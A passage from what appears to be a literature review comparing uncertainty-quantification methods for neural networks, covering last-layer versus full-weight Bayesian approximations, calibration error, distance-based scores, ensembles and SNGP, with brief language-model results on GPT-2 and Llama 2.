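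*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* checked distance informally and measured calibration, but on different data. The method approximates a trained network by a function that is linear in the network's weights, then applies Bayesian inference to either the last layer's weights or all of them. On a toy problem with noisy points from y = x³ and a gap in the middle, plots show that both versions became more uncertain away from the training points, but the paper gives no score for this. On eight of nine standard regression data sets, both versions had an average ECE of at most 0.003, and on the ninth it was at most 0.012.

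Both versions passed the visual check and had low calibration error. But they behaved so similarly throughout that comparing them can't show whether passing the check and having low calibration error tend to occur together.

The paper's only language experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for separating wrong from correct predictions was 0.823 with the last layer alone and 0.842 with all weights, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took a tenth of the time. The experiment measured error detection on familiar reviews, so it did not test whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text or whether the probabilities are calibrated. Chung and colleagues did test Llama 2 on increasingly unfamiliar questions, and the low correlations they found suggest that total entropy is a weak signal of distance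 in language models.

### Which patterns recur

The best-supported pattern is that good calibration on familiar inputs doesn't predict good behavior on distant ones. It appears in the solubility data, the satellite study, and Grefsrud and colleagues' two-dimensional experiments, where well-calibrated networks were overconfident outside the data. In the satellite study, the rankings of the 16 networks by ECE on clear images and at the third cloud level had a Kendall's tau of 0.07, so only about 54 percent of pairs of networks kept their order.

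Scores that use only distance or density often rank errors less well than scores that also use the prediction. This was true for most density methods in the 2021 image study, for the catalysts, and for the descriptor networks in the molecule study. But distance ranked errors better than the mean-variance graph networks did, and DAB came close to an ensemble.

Ensembles were among the best at detecting errors on image tasks, but their uncertainty didn't consistently grow with distance. It rose with distance for redox potential and fell slightly for solubility. Ensembles also had SDA scores near 50 percent, but that test used unsuitable reference points. SNGP had the most consistent record on images. It detected novel inputs and errors well in both studies that included it, though neither measured its ECE.

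Other findings come from one study each. Lehmann and colleagues found that a Gaussian process layer halved overconfidence under cloud, but only with a linear kernel. On one catalyst benchmark, distance gave the best-calibrated error estimates for unfamiliar inputs. Yin and colleagues linked a high distance correlation to a better choice of new training molecules, but the improvement was less than half a percent.
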